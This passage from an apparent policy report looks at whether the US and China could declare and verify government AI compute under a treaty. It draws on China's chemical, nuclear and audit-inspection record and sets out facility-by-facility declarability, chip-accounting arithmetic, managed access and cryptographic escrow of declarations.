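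Military laboratories are the closest thing to a government AI facility in China's chemical declarations. The CWC lets each party make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as testing gas masks, provided it declares the laboratories and opens them to inspection. China has declared two such laboratories at the armed forces' Chemical Defence Institute. Each year it reported what they had made and planned to make, and gave the OPCW an outline of its chemical weapons defence programme. In July 2016 it gave notice that it would close one of the laboratories for safety reasons, according to *Submission of National Declarations to OPCW*, another chapter of the 2016 report.

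China will therefore declare a military site when a treaty permits the work done there and applies the same rule to everyone. But this duty is light, because the treaty caps the laboratories' output and a state reveals little by declaring that it studies how to protect its soldiers. Declaring a military data centre could reveal much more about what the armed forces can do.

### Accusations that routine inspections could not settle

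The United States has doubted for more than twenty years that China's chemical declarations are complete. These doubts are public partly because the Senate's Condition 10 requires a yearly compliance report, according to the introduction to the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024).

In its compliance report for 2001, the State Department concluded that China had an active offensive research programme, undeclared facilities and possibly an undeclared stockpile. By 2005 it claimed only that China kept the ability to mobilise production, according to NTI's *China Chemical Overview*. More recently the concern has been research on toxins and on drugs that could be used as weapons. In 2025 the department reported that this research appeared to violate the treaty, according to The Washington Times (2025).

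China denies having any such programme and points to its inspection record. Hundreds of successful inspections support its claims about the sites it declared, but they cannot show whether it left out others. The American evidence is also hard to judge, because most of it is secret and the United States withdrew part of its earlier conclusion.

Challenge inspections were designed for this kind of dispute, but the United States has never requested one in China. When China signed the treaty in 1993, it declared that other states must not abuse challenge inspections or use them to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons, and it repeated this when it ratified. Unlike section 307, the declaration includes no right to refuse an inspection, but Chinese officials could still cite it to justify closing most of a military site under managed access.

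### Narrow duties in the nuclear field

Like the United States, China could choose how much international checking of its nuclear industry to accept, and it accepted less than the United States did.

| Arrangement | What China accepted | What it has disclosed | What it has left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1989 | To offer civilian facilities from which the IAEA may choose | A short list, including an enrichment plant supplied by Russia | Military sites, and any civilian site it prefers not to offer |
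| Additional Protocol, in force since March 2002 | To report nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons | Exports and joint research | Purely domestic activity |
| Plutonium guidelines of 1997 (INFCIRC/549) | To publish its civilian plutonium stock each year, voluntarily | Figures up to the end of 2016 | Later years, and all military plutonium |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, signed in 1996 and not yet in force | To host eleven monitoring stations and a laboratory | Data from some of the stations, after a long delay | Data from stations not yet in operation |

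China's Additional Protocol helps the IAEA find secret programmes in other countries by showing what China has sold them. It appears to give inspectors no right to visit further sites in China. The United States accepted the whole model protocol but reserved the right to exclude sites, while China left out most of the text and so needed no such right. China's approach is easier for outsiders to understand, because they can read in the protocol what China has not promised, but they learn less about China than about the United States.

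Voluntary disclosures can end easily, as China's plutonium reports did. Nine countries, including China, the United States, Russia and Japan, agreed to publish yearly figures for their civilian plutonium. China reported 40.9 kilograms for the end of 2016, enough for perhaps ten weapons, then stopped reporting without giving a detailed public explanation.

Other governments were worried because the reports stopped while China was expanding its capacity to produce and separate plutonium. It began building a fast reactor in Fujian in late 2017, and was also building a plant to separate plutonium from used fuel. Both have civilian uses, but reactors of this type can also produce plutonium well suited to weapons. China broke no binding rule, and the other eight countries had no procedure for making it resume reporting.

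By contrast, China has become more open with data from its nuclear-test monitoring stations. The stations record earthquakes, low-frequency sound and radioactive particles, and send their readings to an international data centre in Vienna. China built several of them in the 2000s but for years did not send data regularly. Because the test-ban treaty was not in force, China could argue that it did not yet owe any. It began sending data around the end of 2013, after talks with the organisation that runs the network. The organisation certified five Chinese stations from December 2016 onwards and a sixth in August 2025, according to China's State Council Information Office.

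The monitoring stations are the most useful precedent for AI among China's nuclear commitments. Instruments in China now send readings abroad continuously, much as a power meter in a data centre would. But the first station was certified twenty years after China signed the treaty. The stations also monitor for explosions worldwide from sites that China helped to choose, and none is inside a weapons laboratory.

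### Transparency between unequal powers

Chinese officials defend their nuclear secrecy on principle. In the November 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office wrote that nuclear transparency should build trust, take account of each country's security, and be voluntary. It argued that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most in present conditions, and that China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first is its most practical act of transparency. It also said that the countries with the largest arsenals should make verifiable, legally binding cuts, and that others should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe".

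There is a serious military argument behind this. A country with few missiles relies partly on its enemy not knowing where they are. If it published their number and locations, a stronger country might think it could destroy them all in a surprise attack. Publishing the same information would be less dangerous for a country with a much larger force. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thought detailed disclosure about China's arsenal had never been likely.

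The argument has become weaker as China's arsenal has grown. American officials estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024. China has never published its own total. Inspectors also can't verify a promise about intentions, and a government can change it without moving any missiles.

China accepts verification in principle. It supports inspections for a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and a binding verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. This support has committed China to little so far, because neither effort has produced an agreed treaty. The United States rejected a draft of the biological protocol in 2001. China's April 1997 agreement with Russia and three Central Asian states is stronger evidence of what it will accept. The five states agreed to limit their forces within 100 kilometres of their shared borders,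 exchanged figures on troops and weapons, and inspected each other's units. China could evidently accept foreign inspection of ordinary military forces when its neighbours accepted the same and the agreement excluded strategic missiles.

In the white paper's pages on military AI, the government calls for human control of weapons and a broad international framework, but proposes no declarations or inspections. In the pages on cyberspace, it asserts each state's right to control the information infrastructure and data on its territory. China (2026) repeated its general formula of "fair, cooperative, balanced and effective arms control" to the OPCW's Executive Council in March.

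The unequal-powers argument would apply easily to AI compute, because the United States is generally thought to have several times as much as China. Chinese negotiators could say that the stronger side should disclose first. They would also have a particular reason to protect information about chip types, which could show how well American export controls were working and whether any banned chips had got through. The surprise-attack argument fits less well, because a large data centre is hard to hide from satellites and losing one would not leave China unable to retaliate.

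### How American inspectors reached Chinese audit papers

China changed its position most clearly over the audits of companies listed on US stock exchanges. A 2002 US law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of auditors, to inspect every firm that audits such companies. The PCAOB does this by reading the firms' working papers, which record what the auditors checked and found.

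For years China refused to let the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspect audit firms there. Chinese law required business records to stay in the country and restricted foreign access to anything related to state secrets, according to The Accountant. Rules issued in 2009 added that Chinese regulators should mainly conduct any on-site inspections themselves. By the early 2020s, mainland China and Hong Kong were the only two jurisdictions that still blocked PCAOB inspections, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*.

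In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, under which the affected companies would lose the right to trade in the United States if China obstructed the board for three years in a row. About 270 companies faced removal starting in 2024. In April 2022 the Chinese securities regulator proposed dropping the rule that its own staff should lead inspections, as investingLive's *China moved to improve cooperation with the US on company listing issues* (2022) reported. On 26 August the two sides signed an agreement.

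PCAOB (2022), the board's own account of the inspections, lists the three conditions it had set. The board would choose the firms and audits without consulting Chinese officials, see complete working papers and keep what it needed, and interview anyone involved. It then sent more than thirty staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to examine eight audits at two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. It deliberately included types of client that China had previously treated as too sensitive, such as large state-owned companies. The board found that nobody had withheld or blacked out anything, and in December it declared that it had full access.

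Chinese officials described the arrangement differently, saying that the Americans would receive papers through the Chinese regulator, which would also take part in the interviews. The two versions are compatible, since the PCAOB recorded that the Chinese regulator arranged for witnesses to appear and that Chinese authorities transferred the documents. The Chinese government could say that it had kept control of the process, while the Americans still got what they had asked for.

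China changed the written rules only after the inspections had begun. In February 2023 four bodies, including the national secrecy authority, replaced the 2009 rules with new ones that took effect on 31 March and dropped the requirement for Chinese-led inspections. Companies and auditors still need Chinese approval before they cooperate with a foreign regulator. The Law on Guarding State Secrets stayed in force throughout, and the legislature tightened it a year later without ending the inspections. Officials could therefore start the inspections by deciding to cooperate and later regularise them through ministerial rules.

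In May 2023 the board reported that its inspections had found serious deficiencies in all four of the audits it reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers. In July 2025 the board permanently barred a Hong Kong firm and fined it and its only partner $75,000 over audits of Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). Luckin was the Chinese coffee chain whose invented sales had helped persuade Congress to pass the 2020 law.

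Some American officials still suspect that China gives inspectors less access than it appears to. In February 2026 Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told senators that the board's new members would examine this. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) describes a suspicion that China was gaming the agreement. That October, four years after the agreement, the board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, visited the mainland and watched his inspectors still at work in Shanghai. It was the first such visit by a head of the board, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

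### How far the audit agreement carries over

The audit agreement is good evidence that China can relax its secrecy rules quickly. China had refused inspections for more than a decade, but they began five months after the draft rule change. Foreign officials also chose what to inspect, which is more than the CWC allows the American or Chinese government to do in the other's factories.

But China was responding to a threat. Erica Williams, the board's chair at the time, said in a PCAOB statement that access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created". The penalty was automatic, it fell on Chinese companies and their investors, and China could avoid it by opening some files. An AI treaty would have no such penalty unless negotiators found one. The United States could offer or withhold advanced chips, but China is trying hard to stop needing them, and its armed forces would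 probably not give up their secrets to get more chips.

China could also keep its most sensitive information from the inspectors. Under the 2023 rules, a company must get official approval before giving its own auditor anything that contains a state secret. Inspectors can tell whether someone has blacked out a page in the auditor's file, but they may never learn about a document that the company withheld from the auditor. This weakness may explain part of the American suspicion. A declaration that officials have screened for secrets has the same weakness.

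Companies could also avoid inspection by delisting. On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange, citing low trading volumes and the cost of staying listed. Whatever their reasons, leaving meant that the board would not inspect their future audits. Under a treaty that covered every large data centre, China could not quietly remove its most sensitive sites and would have to decide how to handle them.

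The audit agreement is encouraging for commercial data centres, because their operators are companies with foreign customers and investors, and much of what inspectors would want is business records. State-owned cloud companies are a harder case, but the board did get to see audits of state-owned firms. The agreement proves very little about military and intelligence sites, because the board never asked to enter one. Better evidence for those sites comes from the Chemical Defence Institute, where China declared military work that a treaty expressly allowed, and from the 1997 border agreement, under which China and neighbouring states showed each other their forces.

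## Which government AI facilities each country could declare

Suppose a treaty required each country to declare every site with more computing power than 1,000 H100s. The country would have to state the site's location, owner, operator, use, power capacity, and the type and number of its chips. It would also have to admit inspectors to check the declaration. Neither government has proposed such a duty. The threshold is well above the sixteen H100s in the campaigners' draft treaty, so countries would not have to declare small racks in government offices.

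The threshold has to measure performance, because a list of "AI chips" could miss the world's top-ranked supercomputer, China's LineShine. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* reports that LineShine runs entirely on general-purpose processors, without accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI work. Its theoretical peak is 2.736 exaflops on 64-bit numbers (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second). The draft treaty's formula converts that to about 11,000 H100-equivalents (2,736,000 × 64 ÷ 15,840). This probably overstates LineShine's performance, since in a test that allowed lower precision it reached 7.92 exaflops, roughly the theoretical 16-bit speed of 8,000 H100s.

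Each facility below falls into one or more of four classes. The first covers facts that officials could declare now because they are already public or at least not secret. The second covers facts that would need an executive decision, from the President or an agency head in the United States and from the Party leadership or a competent ministry in China. The third covers cases that would need a new statute, because the government would have to compel a private owner or share information that Congress has barred it from sharing. The fourth covers sites likely to be excluded. Placing a site there is a political forecast, since the law would usually permit its declaration.

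### American facilities

Lux, an AI supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, would be easy to declare. It opened to scientists in November 2026 with more than 4,000 AMD MI355X chips, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026), which cites the laboratory's web page. TechRadar checked the count by dividing the machine's published peak speed by the speed of one chip, which gave about 4,030. That is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, the treaty's unit. The laboratory has also described some of the first users' work publicly, including fusion plant design and river forecasting.

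The Energy Department's science programme gets only about half of Lux's time. The rest goes to AMD, which shared the cost, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). The laboratory could still declare all the chips and let inspectors count them, because the machine is in a federal building. But the laboratory might not know what AMD's customers were running, and inspectors might need a warrant to read those customers' files.

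Private investment could make the next open-science supercomputers harder to inspect. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, wants a centre with 100,000 chips and expects private investors to put at least $6 billion into the first phase (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). A company that owned the building could insist that inspectors get a warrant, even though the machine did no secret work.

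El Capitan, the weapons computer at Lawrence Livermore, is several times larger than Lux, and most of the information for its declaration form is already public. Its operators submit it to the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers. The weapons laboratories also announce machines before they are built. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, named two computers planned for Los Alamos and gave their chip platform and delivery years (Bennet 2026, *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*).

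Livermore would be harder to inspect than to declare. The Energy Department would have to agree to admit foreigners to a classified computing hall under managed access, and the Atomic Energy Act would still keep nuclear code and data from an international inspectorate.

The Army is about to acquire computing power that hardly fits the categories of "military" and "private". In March 2026 it chose companies to build huge data centres at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* quoted an Army spokesperson as saying that the developers would finance, build and operate them entirely with private money, on fifty-year leases. Instead of rent, the Army would take part of the computing capacity, and the developers could sell what the Army did not need.

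The planned Fort Bliss complex would draw three gigawatts, enough for almost two million H100s at the 1.53 kilowatts per chip used earlier. If the Army took only 1 per cent, it would have about 20,000, as many as the hypothetical National Security Agency (NSA) cluster. Officials could declare the complex's location, developer and planned power now. They would need a statute to make the company report its chips or to obtain a warrant for treaty inspectors. If the Army's share was secret, they would also need an executive decision to release it. The Army has since offered land at nine other bases (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*), so more such sites may follow.

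The NSA's data centre in Utah is government property, so no private owner could object to declaring it. The President could authorise a declaration but almost certainly would not. The agency resisted releasing the site's water bills, and a rival would learn much more from a chip count.

Amazon's classified cloud regions present nearly all these difficulties. In August 2026, Amazon announced that it and Nvidia planned to install 100,000 GPUs, the usual kind of AI chip, for government work at Impact Level 6 (the Defense Department's standard for clouds that hold Secret information) and above. The announcement did not list the sites.

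Capacity could exceed the announced total. An earlier Amazon plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret, Secret and unclassified government regions (Maruccia, *Amazon is building a massive $50 billion AI cloud*). That could power about 850,000 H100s, but outsiders cannot tell how Amazon will divide the capacity among the regions. Amazon's competitors for this work include CoreWeave, a cloud company, and Leidos, a defence contractor, which plan to run an AI cloud for intelligence and defence agencies inside data centres accredited to handle intelligence secrets (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

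These clouds are also gaining new kinds of users. Since mid-2026, defence contractors have been able to run their own classified work in the same Amazon regions that the Pentagon uses, according to MeriTalk's *AWS Unveils Classified Cloud for Defense Contractors, New Funding Initiatives*. NNSA (2026) has also set up a cloud with Amazon for secret nuclear weapons data, so the Atomic Energy Act's restrictions now apply to a commercial provider's service. The President could release a national total for all classified clouds, but a list of buildings seems much less likely. Treaty inspectors would need the company's consent or a warrant, as well as the agencies' permission.

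### Chinese facilities

LineShine is the easiest Chinese machine to declare. It entered the Top500 at number one in June 2026. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026) gives its builder, its location at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, its processor type and its power use of 42.2 megawatts. The article also reports 13.79 million cores, with 304 per processor, which implies about 45,000 processors. Because this information is lawfully public, the hardware fields of a declaration should need no further approval.

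A year earlier, China had added nothing new to the list, and Shilov's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500* described Chinese supercomputing as secretive. The most likely explanation for the change is that officials now want the publicity, particularly for a machine built with Chinese processors. Disclosure was still limited, as the list's organisers reported no other big Chinese system in November 2026.

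The use field would cause more argument. Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026) described simulations of silicon and of solid-state batteries. But in 2021 the US government put the Shenzhen centre on its export blacklist, along with several other Chinese supercomputing organisations, and accused them of supporting military modernisation. American officials would therefore probably not accept "scientific research" as the declared use without an inspection, which would need official approval.

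China's state telecom companies run some of the country's largest commercial clouds and publicise their capacity. When China Mobile opened an AI data centre in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, in 2024, it claimed about 20,000 AI chips and 6.7 exaflops at 16 bits, roughly equivalent to 6,800 H100s. The government owns the company and could tell it to report, but would still have to decide whether a complete list of such sites was a state secret and whether the data-export rules allowed the company to send the figures abroad.

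Beijing might most want to leave the chip type field blank. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). If a Chinese operator had obtained banned chips, an honest declaration would help those governments find the supplier. Any capacity the operator had reserved for the police or the armed forces would be even more sensitive.

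The obvious candidate for a military research cluster is the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, which belongs to the armed forces. It designed Tianhe-2, the world's top-ranked supercomputer from 2013 to 2016. China published that machine's processor count and power use, but the machine went to a civilian centre in Guangzhou. The university does not appear to publish comparable figures for computers it keeps for military research. The Central Military Commission could release them, but nothing in its record suggests it would.

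### The result for each facility

| Facility | Declaration | Inspection | Legal bar | Political unwillingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Lux, open science | Declarable now | Possible now | None for the hardware; a warrant may be necessary for customers' files | Low |
| US: El Capitan, weapons laboratory | Hardware declarable now; nuclear code and data need a new statute | After an executive decision | Atomic Energy Act, for code and data only | Low for the hardware, high for access |
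| US: Fort Bliss, private site on Army land | Location and power now; the Army's share after an executive decision; the company's chip count needs a new statute | Needs a new statute, unless the company consents | No duty on the company to report; Fourth Amendment; possible classification of the Army's share | Moderate |
| US: NSA data centre, Utah | Likely to be excluded | Likely to be excluded | Classification, which the President can lift | Very high |
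| US: Amazon's classified regions | National total after an executive decision; individual sites likely to be excluded | Likely to be excluded; otherwise needs a new statute, unless the company consents | Classification; Fourth Amendment | High |
| China: LineShine, national supercomputing centre | Declarable now | After an executive decision | Official approval for inspectors | Low for the hardware, higher for use |
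| China: China Mobile, Hohhot | After an executive decision | After an executive decision | Approval under secrecy and data-export rules | Moderate, mainly over chip types and reserved capacity |
| China: National University of Defense Technology | Likely to be excluded | Likely to be excluded | Military secrecy, which the Central Military Commission can lift | Very high |

No law in the table absolutely forbids a government from declaring its own hardware. A new statute is needed only for facilities in the American rows, mainly because private companies own the buildings. At the sites that matter most to the other side, the obstacle is that leaders could authorize a declaration but do not want to.

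Recent diplomacy suggests that this reluctance is strong. In September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, President Trump said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In February of that year, both countries had declined to sign non-binding principles on military AI that encouraged openness about oversight only where possible. Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*, citing Reuters, reported that 35 of the more than 80 countries present signed them. VOA reported that by mid-November the two governments' channel for warning each other of AI incidents was still not operating. Leaders can change their minds, as China did over its audit papers, but a chip count from a military laboratory is a far larger request than the audit papers, the principles or the warning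 channel.

The technical obstacles look easier to overcome. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. States would have to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted to check sensitive records. The researchers expected severe political difficulty in verifying detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

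### Counting the missing chips

Exclusions reduce confidence by an amount that one can roughly calculate. The numbers here are invented. Suppose outside analysts estimate that a country has 10 million advanced chips, give or take 10 per cent, and the country declares 8.5 million. The true stock is then between 9 and 11 million, so:

unaccounted chips = estimated stock − declared chips = 0.5 to 2.5 million

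Some of those chips are in sites the treaty lets the country exclude, and others may be in sites it has illegally hidden. An outsider can't tell which are which, so a country with no hidden chips would look the same as one with two million.

Now suppose that inspectors verify one further number, the total at all the excluded sites together, without learning where the sites are. If that total is 1.5 million, they have accounted for 10 million chips:

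hidden chips = estimated stock − declared chips − excluded chips

The maximum number of hidden chips falls to 1 million. The calculated minimum is minus 1 million, which is impossible, so the real minimum is zero and the analysts' lowest estimates of the stock must have been too low. Verifying one number has narrowed the range from 2 million chips wide to 1 million.

| Verified total at excluded sites | Chips that could still be hidden |
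|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 0 to 2 million |
| 1 million | 0 to 1.5 million |
| 1.5 million | 0 to 1 million |
| 2 million | 0 to 0.5 million |

Verifying a small excluded total lowers the range of possible unaccounted chips, but narrows it only if the lower end would otherwise fall below zero. With 500,000 excluded chips, the range still spans 2 million. The remaining uncertainty comes from the outside estimate, and only a better estimate would reduce it. If the analysts could cut their error to 5 per cent, the range would be 1 to 2 million unaccounted chips, even before anyone had verified anything about the excluded sites.

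An unverified total would not narrow the original range. Suppose the country announces that its excluded sites hold 1.5 million chips. That matches the middle estimate, but a government with something to hide could have chosen the number for that reason. It might have 500,000 chips at the excluded sites and another million at a secret one. The number of unchecked chips would still be somewhere between 0.5 and 2.5 million. The announcement might have some value later, since a defector or a leaked purchase record could prove that the government had lied in a formal declaration.

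China already publishes an unverified national figure of this kind. Global Times reported that an industry ministry official put the country's "intelligent computing capacity" at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146 per cent in a year. That equals about 2.6 million H100s if the ministry measures at 16 bits. The single total does not show whether military clusters are included. At that growth rate, capacity increases by 10 per cent in about 39 days, so two honest counts made six weeks apart would differ by more than the analysts' whole margin of error. The declaration, the excluded total and the outside estimate would therefore all have to refer to the same date.

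### Whether an agreement can survive exclusions

Critics of exclusions can point out that a verified count of chips does not show how the chips are used. In the example, inspectors would know that 1.5 million chips were at the excluded sites, but not what they were being used for. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model could move the project, with its staff and data, into a building that was off limits to inspectors, and would not need a hidden data centre.

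How much this matters depends mostly on where the treaty sets its limit on training runs. One H100 working at 40 per cent of its theoretical 16-bit speed performs about 1.25 × 10²² operations in a year. Dividing the limit by that figure gives the number of excluded chips that could reach it within a year:

| Limit on a training run | H100s that could reach it in a year |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations, as in the draft treaty | 80 |
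| 10²⁶ operations | 8,000 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 80,000 |

At the draft treaty's limit of 80 chips, the critics are right. No sizeable intelligence agency could fit its work onto so few chips, and an exclusion large enough to cover that work would let a state secretly break the treaty's central rule. Keeping each excluded site small would not help, because the sites could train a model together over a network. Scher and Thiergart add that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a limit that is safe when states sign the treaty would later become too high.

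The American examples suggest another way dangerous work could escape a treaty. If the treaty excluded everything on military land, it could miss almost two million H100s' worth of mostly commercial capacity at Fort Bliss. If it excluded classified clouds, it would also exclude the contractors that now share them. An AI company with a defence contract might then do some of its most advanced training there, with the government's encouragement. Negotiators could reduce this risk by excluding only the capacity that an agency itself uses, but someone would have to check which capacity that was.

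The argument for tolerating exclusions is that chips at the excluded sites are needed for other work. An agency that uses its chips to sort intercepted phone calls around the clock would have to stop doing so, or buy more chips, before it could train a huge model. If inspectors knew the total number of chips and could see that it was not growing, they could work out the largest training run the excluded sites could carry out. Scher and Thiergart describe similar accounting for declared data centres, where the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Baker and colleagues chose a scale of thousands of chips, which likewise implies that states can tolerate some unmonitored computing below that level.

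Baker and colleagues suggest supplementing chip counts with whistleblowers, staff interviews and espionage, each of which could provide separate evidence of cheating. These methods would be weakest at the excluded sites, where governments choose staff for their discretion and can imprison them for talking. Baker and colleagues also note that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, but they would lose that evidence at excluded sites, where the treaty would make refusal lawful.

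Exclusions seem tolerable in an agreement that only requires declarations, or in one that limits only very large training runs, but they are hard to reconcile with a low limit. At 10²⁷ operations, the hypothetical NSA cluster of 20,000 chips would need about four years to reach the limit, so an agreement could probably leave out a few clusters of that size. But Amazon's planned 100,000 chips for classified work would alone exceed the 80,000 excluded chips that the limit could safely allow. Outside estimates would also be too imprecise to check compliance with that cap. In the example, their margin of error was a million chips, more than twelve times the cap, so each side would need a verified count of the other's excluded chips before it could rely on the limit.

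## Legal arrangements that would allow more to be declared

To verify how many chips a country keeps at excluded sites, inspectors would need either some access to buildings that neither government wants to open or a way to check a list without reading it. Several legal arrangements could help. The President or the Chinese leadership could adopt some by order, while others would need an Act of Congress.

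### Managed access in a computer hall

If negotiators copied the CWC's list of protective measures, which lets a host cover its computers and log them off, the host could comply with the treaty while showing inspectors only covered racks.

An AI treaty would need to list what the host may not cover during an inspection, such as the racks, the power supply and the network cables. The host could still hide papers, screens and any label that names a programme, and might also hide serial numbers, which could identify a supplier. The chip type would have to stay visible because inspectors need it to convert their chip count into H100-equivalents.

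Inspectors could check the hypothetical NSA cluster of 20,000 H100s this way. With eight chips per server and four servers per rack, the cluster would fill 625 racks, say 25 in each of 25 rooms. The host would give the inspectors a scale plan of the site, as Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex requires. The inspectors would pick five rooms at random, count the racks, and ask staff to slide out a few servers so that they could count the chips.

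If the agency has put undeclared machines in five of the 25 rooms, the chance that the inspectors miss all of them is:

20/25 × 19/24 × 18/23 × 17/22 × 16/21 ≈ 0.29

They would therefore catch the agency about 71 per cent of the time, or 94 per cent if they could choose ten rooms. If only one room held undeclared machines, they would find it only 20 per cent of the time by choosing five. Random selection catches large understatements much more reliably than small ones.

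A power meter would help detect extra machines in the rest of the building. The cluster should draw about 31 megawatts at full load, so a reading of 45 would suggest that other machines are running. A low reading would not rule them out, because the operator could leave machines idle during the visit. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that energy readings give only a coarse estimate of computing and may reveal only large violations. The agency might also object to a permanent meter, since a surge in power use could show when its analysts were busiest. Monthly totals would reveal less about the timing of their work.

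The model, its data and the agency's purposes would all stay hidden. By counting chips and measuring power, inspectors cannot tell whether a facility spent a month sorting phone calls or training a model. Scher and Thiergart describe a physical limit that might help them tell the difference. The operator would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not the far larger flow of data that groups must exchange to train a model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

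Whether this limit works depends on the treaty's threshold. A group of 128 H100s alone could reach the draft treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about seven and a half months, but would need more than 60 years to reach 10²⁶. The limit would also prevent legitimate training, so the NSA would have to train its translation model somewhere else.

Managed access of this kind would ease the secrecy obstacle at government-owned sites without a new statute. Negotiators would write the rules into the treaty, and the President or China's military authorities would approve each site. Managed access would not give inspectors a right to enter Amazon's buildings.

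### Confidential declarations

A government could avoid declassifying its figures by giving its declaration only to the other party, or only to a few cleared people at the treaty body. The US President could approve either arrangement, though giving the declaration to China would require an exception to the disclosure policy. Congress would have to act only if the declaration contained Restricted Data, or if Congress had already banned classified information from AI declarations, as it did for declarations under the nuclear protocol.

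If the two governments exchanged lists directly, each would get the facts it wanted and could check them against its own intelligence, but each would also give a list of possible targets to the country most likely to use it. An international staff could receive the lists instead and keep them from the rival government, though governments may not trust the staff. Chayes's *Arms Control and Verification* (2021) describes how moving verification from the parties to international organisations raised doubts about those organisations' objectivity and competence.

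A small cleared staff seems best suited to verifying a single number. Twenty people could inspect the excluded sites and tell both governments only that the sites held 1.5 million chips in total. This would supply the figure missing from the earlier example without revealing any location. A government would still have to let those twenty people into its most secret buildings, and a spy among them could reveal everything they saw.

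Harack and colleagues suggest that states could move between these forms over time. Third-party inspectors could go first, with their reports reaching the other side only after a delay. The parties could shorten the delay as trust grew, and eventually inspect each other directly.

### Sealed declarations

A state could also commit itself to a complete list now and reveal the contents later. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) proposed this for nuclear warheads because most states were reluctant to make baseline declarations. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) applied the idea to North Korea, which would not want to give the United States a map of its weapons sites before knowing whether talks would succeed.

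The method relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, but even a tiny change produces a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the text. The example below uses a state with four secret sites and invented codes, which are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Random number added | Fingerprint |
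|---|---|---|
| Northern base, 20,000 chips | 58213 | 7c1e |
| Coastal laboratory, 3,000 chips | 90447 | b209 |
| Desert depot, 8,000 chips | 13676 | 93d4 |
| Capital annex, 1,500 chips | 72090 | 0e67 |

1. Officials write the entries, add a different random number to each, and calculate the four fingerprints.
2. They join the fingerprints in pairs and hash each pair. The upper pair gives 51fa and the lower pair gives c8a2.
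3. They hash those two codes together, which gives e45b, and hand this one code to the other side.
4. Two years later they open the desert depot's entry. They reveal its text and random number, along with the codes 0e67 and 51fa.
5. The other side hashes the entry to get 93d4, combines that with 0e67 to get c8a2, and combines that with 51fa. If the result is e45b, the entry was on the original list.

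The other three sites stay secret. The state can't alter the desert depot's chip count, because the last code would no longer match.

The random numbers prevent guessing. Without them, an analyst who had a list of ten likely places and thought each might hold up to a million chips, in round hundreds, would have only 100,000 possible entries to test. A laptop could hash them all in about a second and see which matched. Adding a 128-bit random number to each entry gives every guess about 3 × 10³⁸ versions, which is too many to search. Each entry needs its own random number because opening an entry reveals its number, and an analyst could then guess any other entries that used the same one.

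Philippe and colleagues add a second random number, supplied by the other side, which proves that the state wrote the entry after receiving it. They would also put some facts in a deeper layer, so that officials could reveal a site's location in one year and its contents in another. A state could reveal an AI declaration one field at a time, with the location first, then the chip count, and what the site is used for last, if at all.

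The design also covers sites missing from the list. It divides North Korea into 151,200 squares about a mile across and gives every square an entry that records either a site or nothing. At the same scale, the mainland United States would need roughly five million squares, which an ordinary computer could handle. If American officials suspected a building in western China, they would name its square, and China would prove whether its list included a site there. If it did, both sides would wait for a scheduled inspection; if it didn't, China would have to admit a special inspection. Even a truthful answer would put China at some disadvantage, because it would confirm a rival's guess. The treaty would need to limit the number of questions, or each side could map the other's secret sites square by square.

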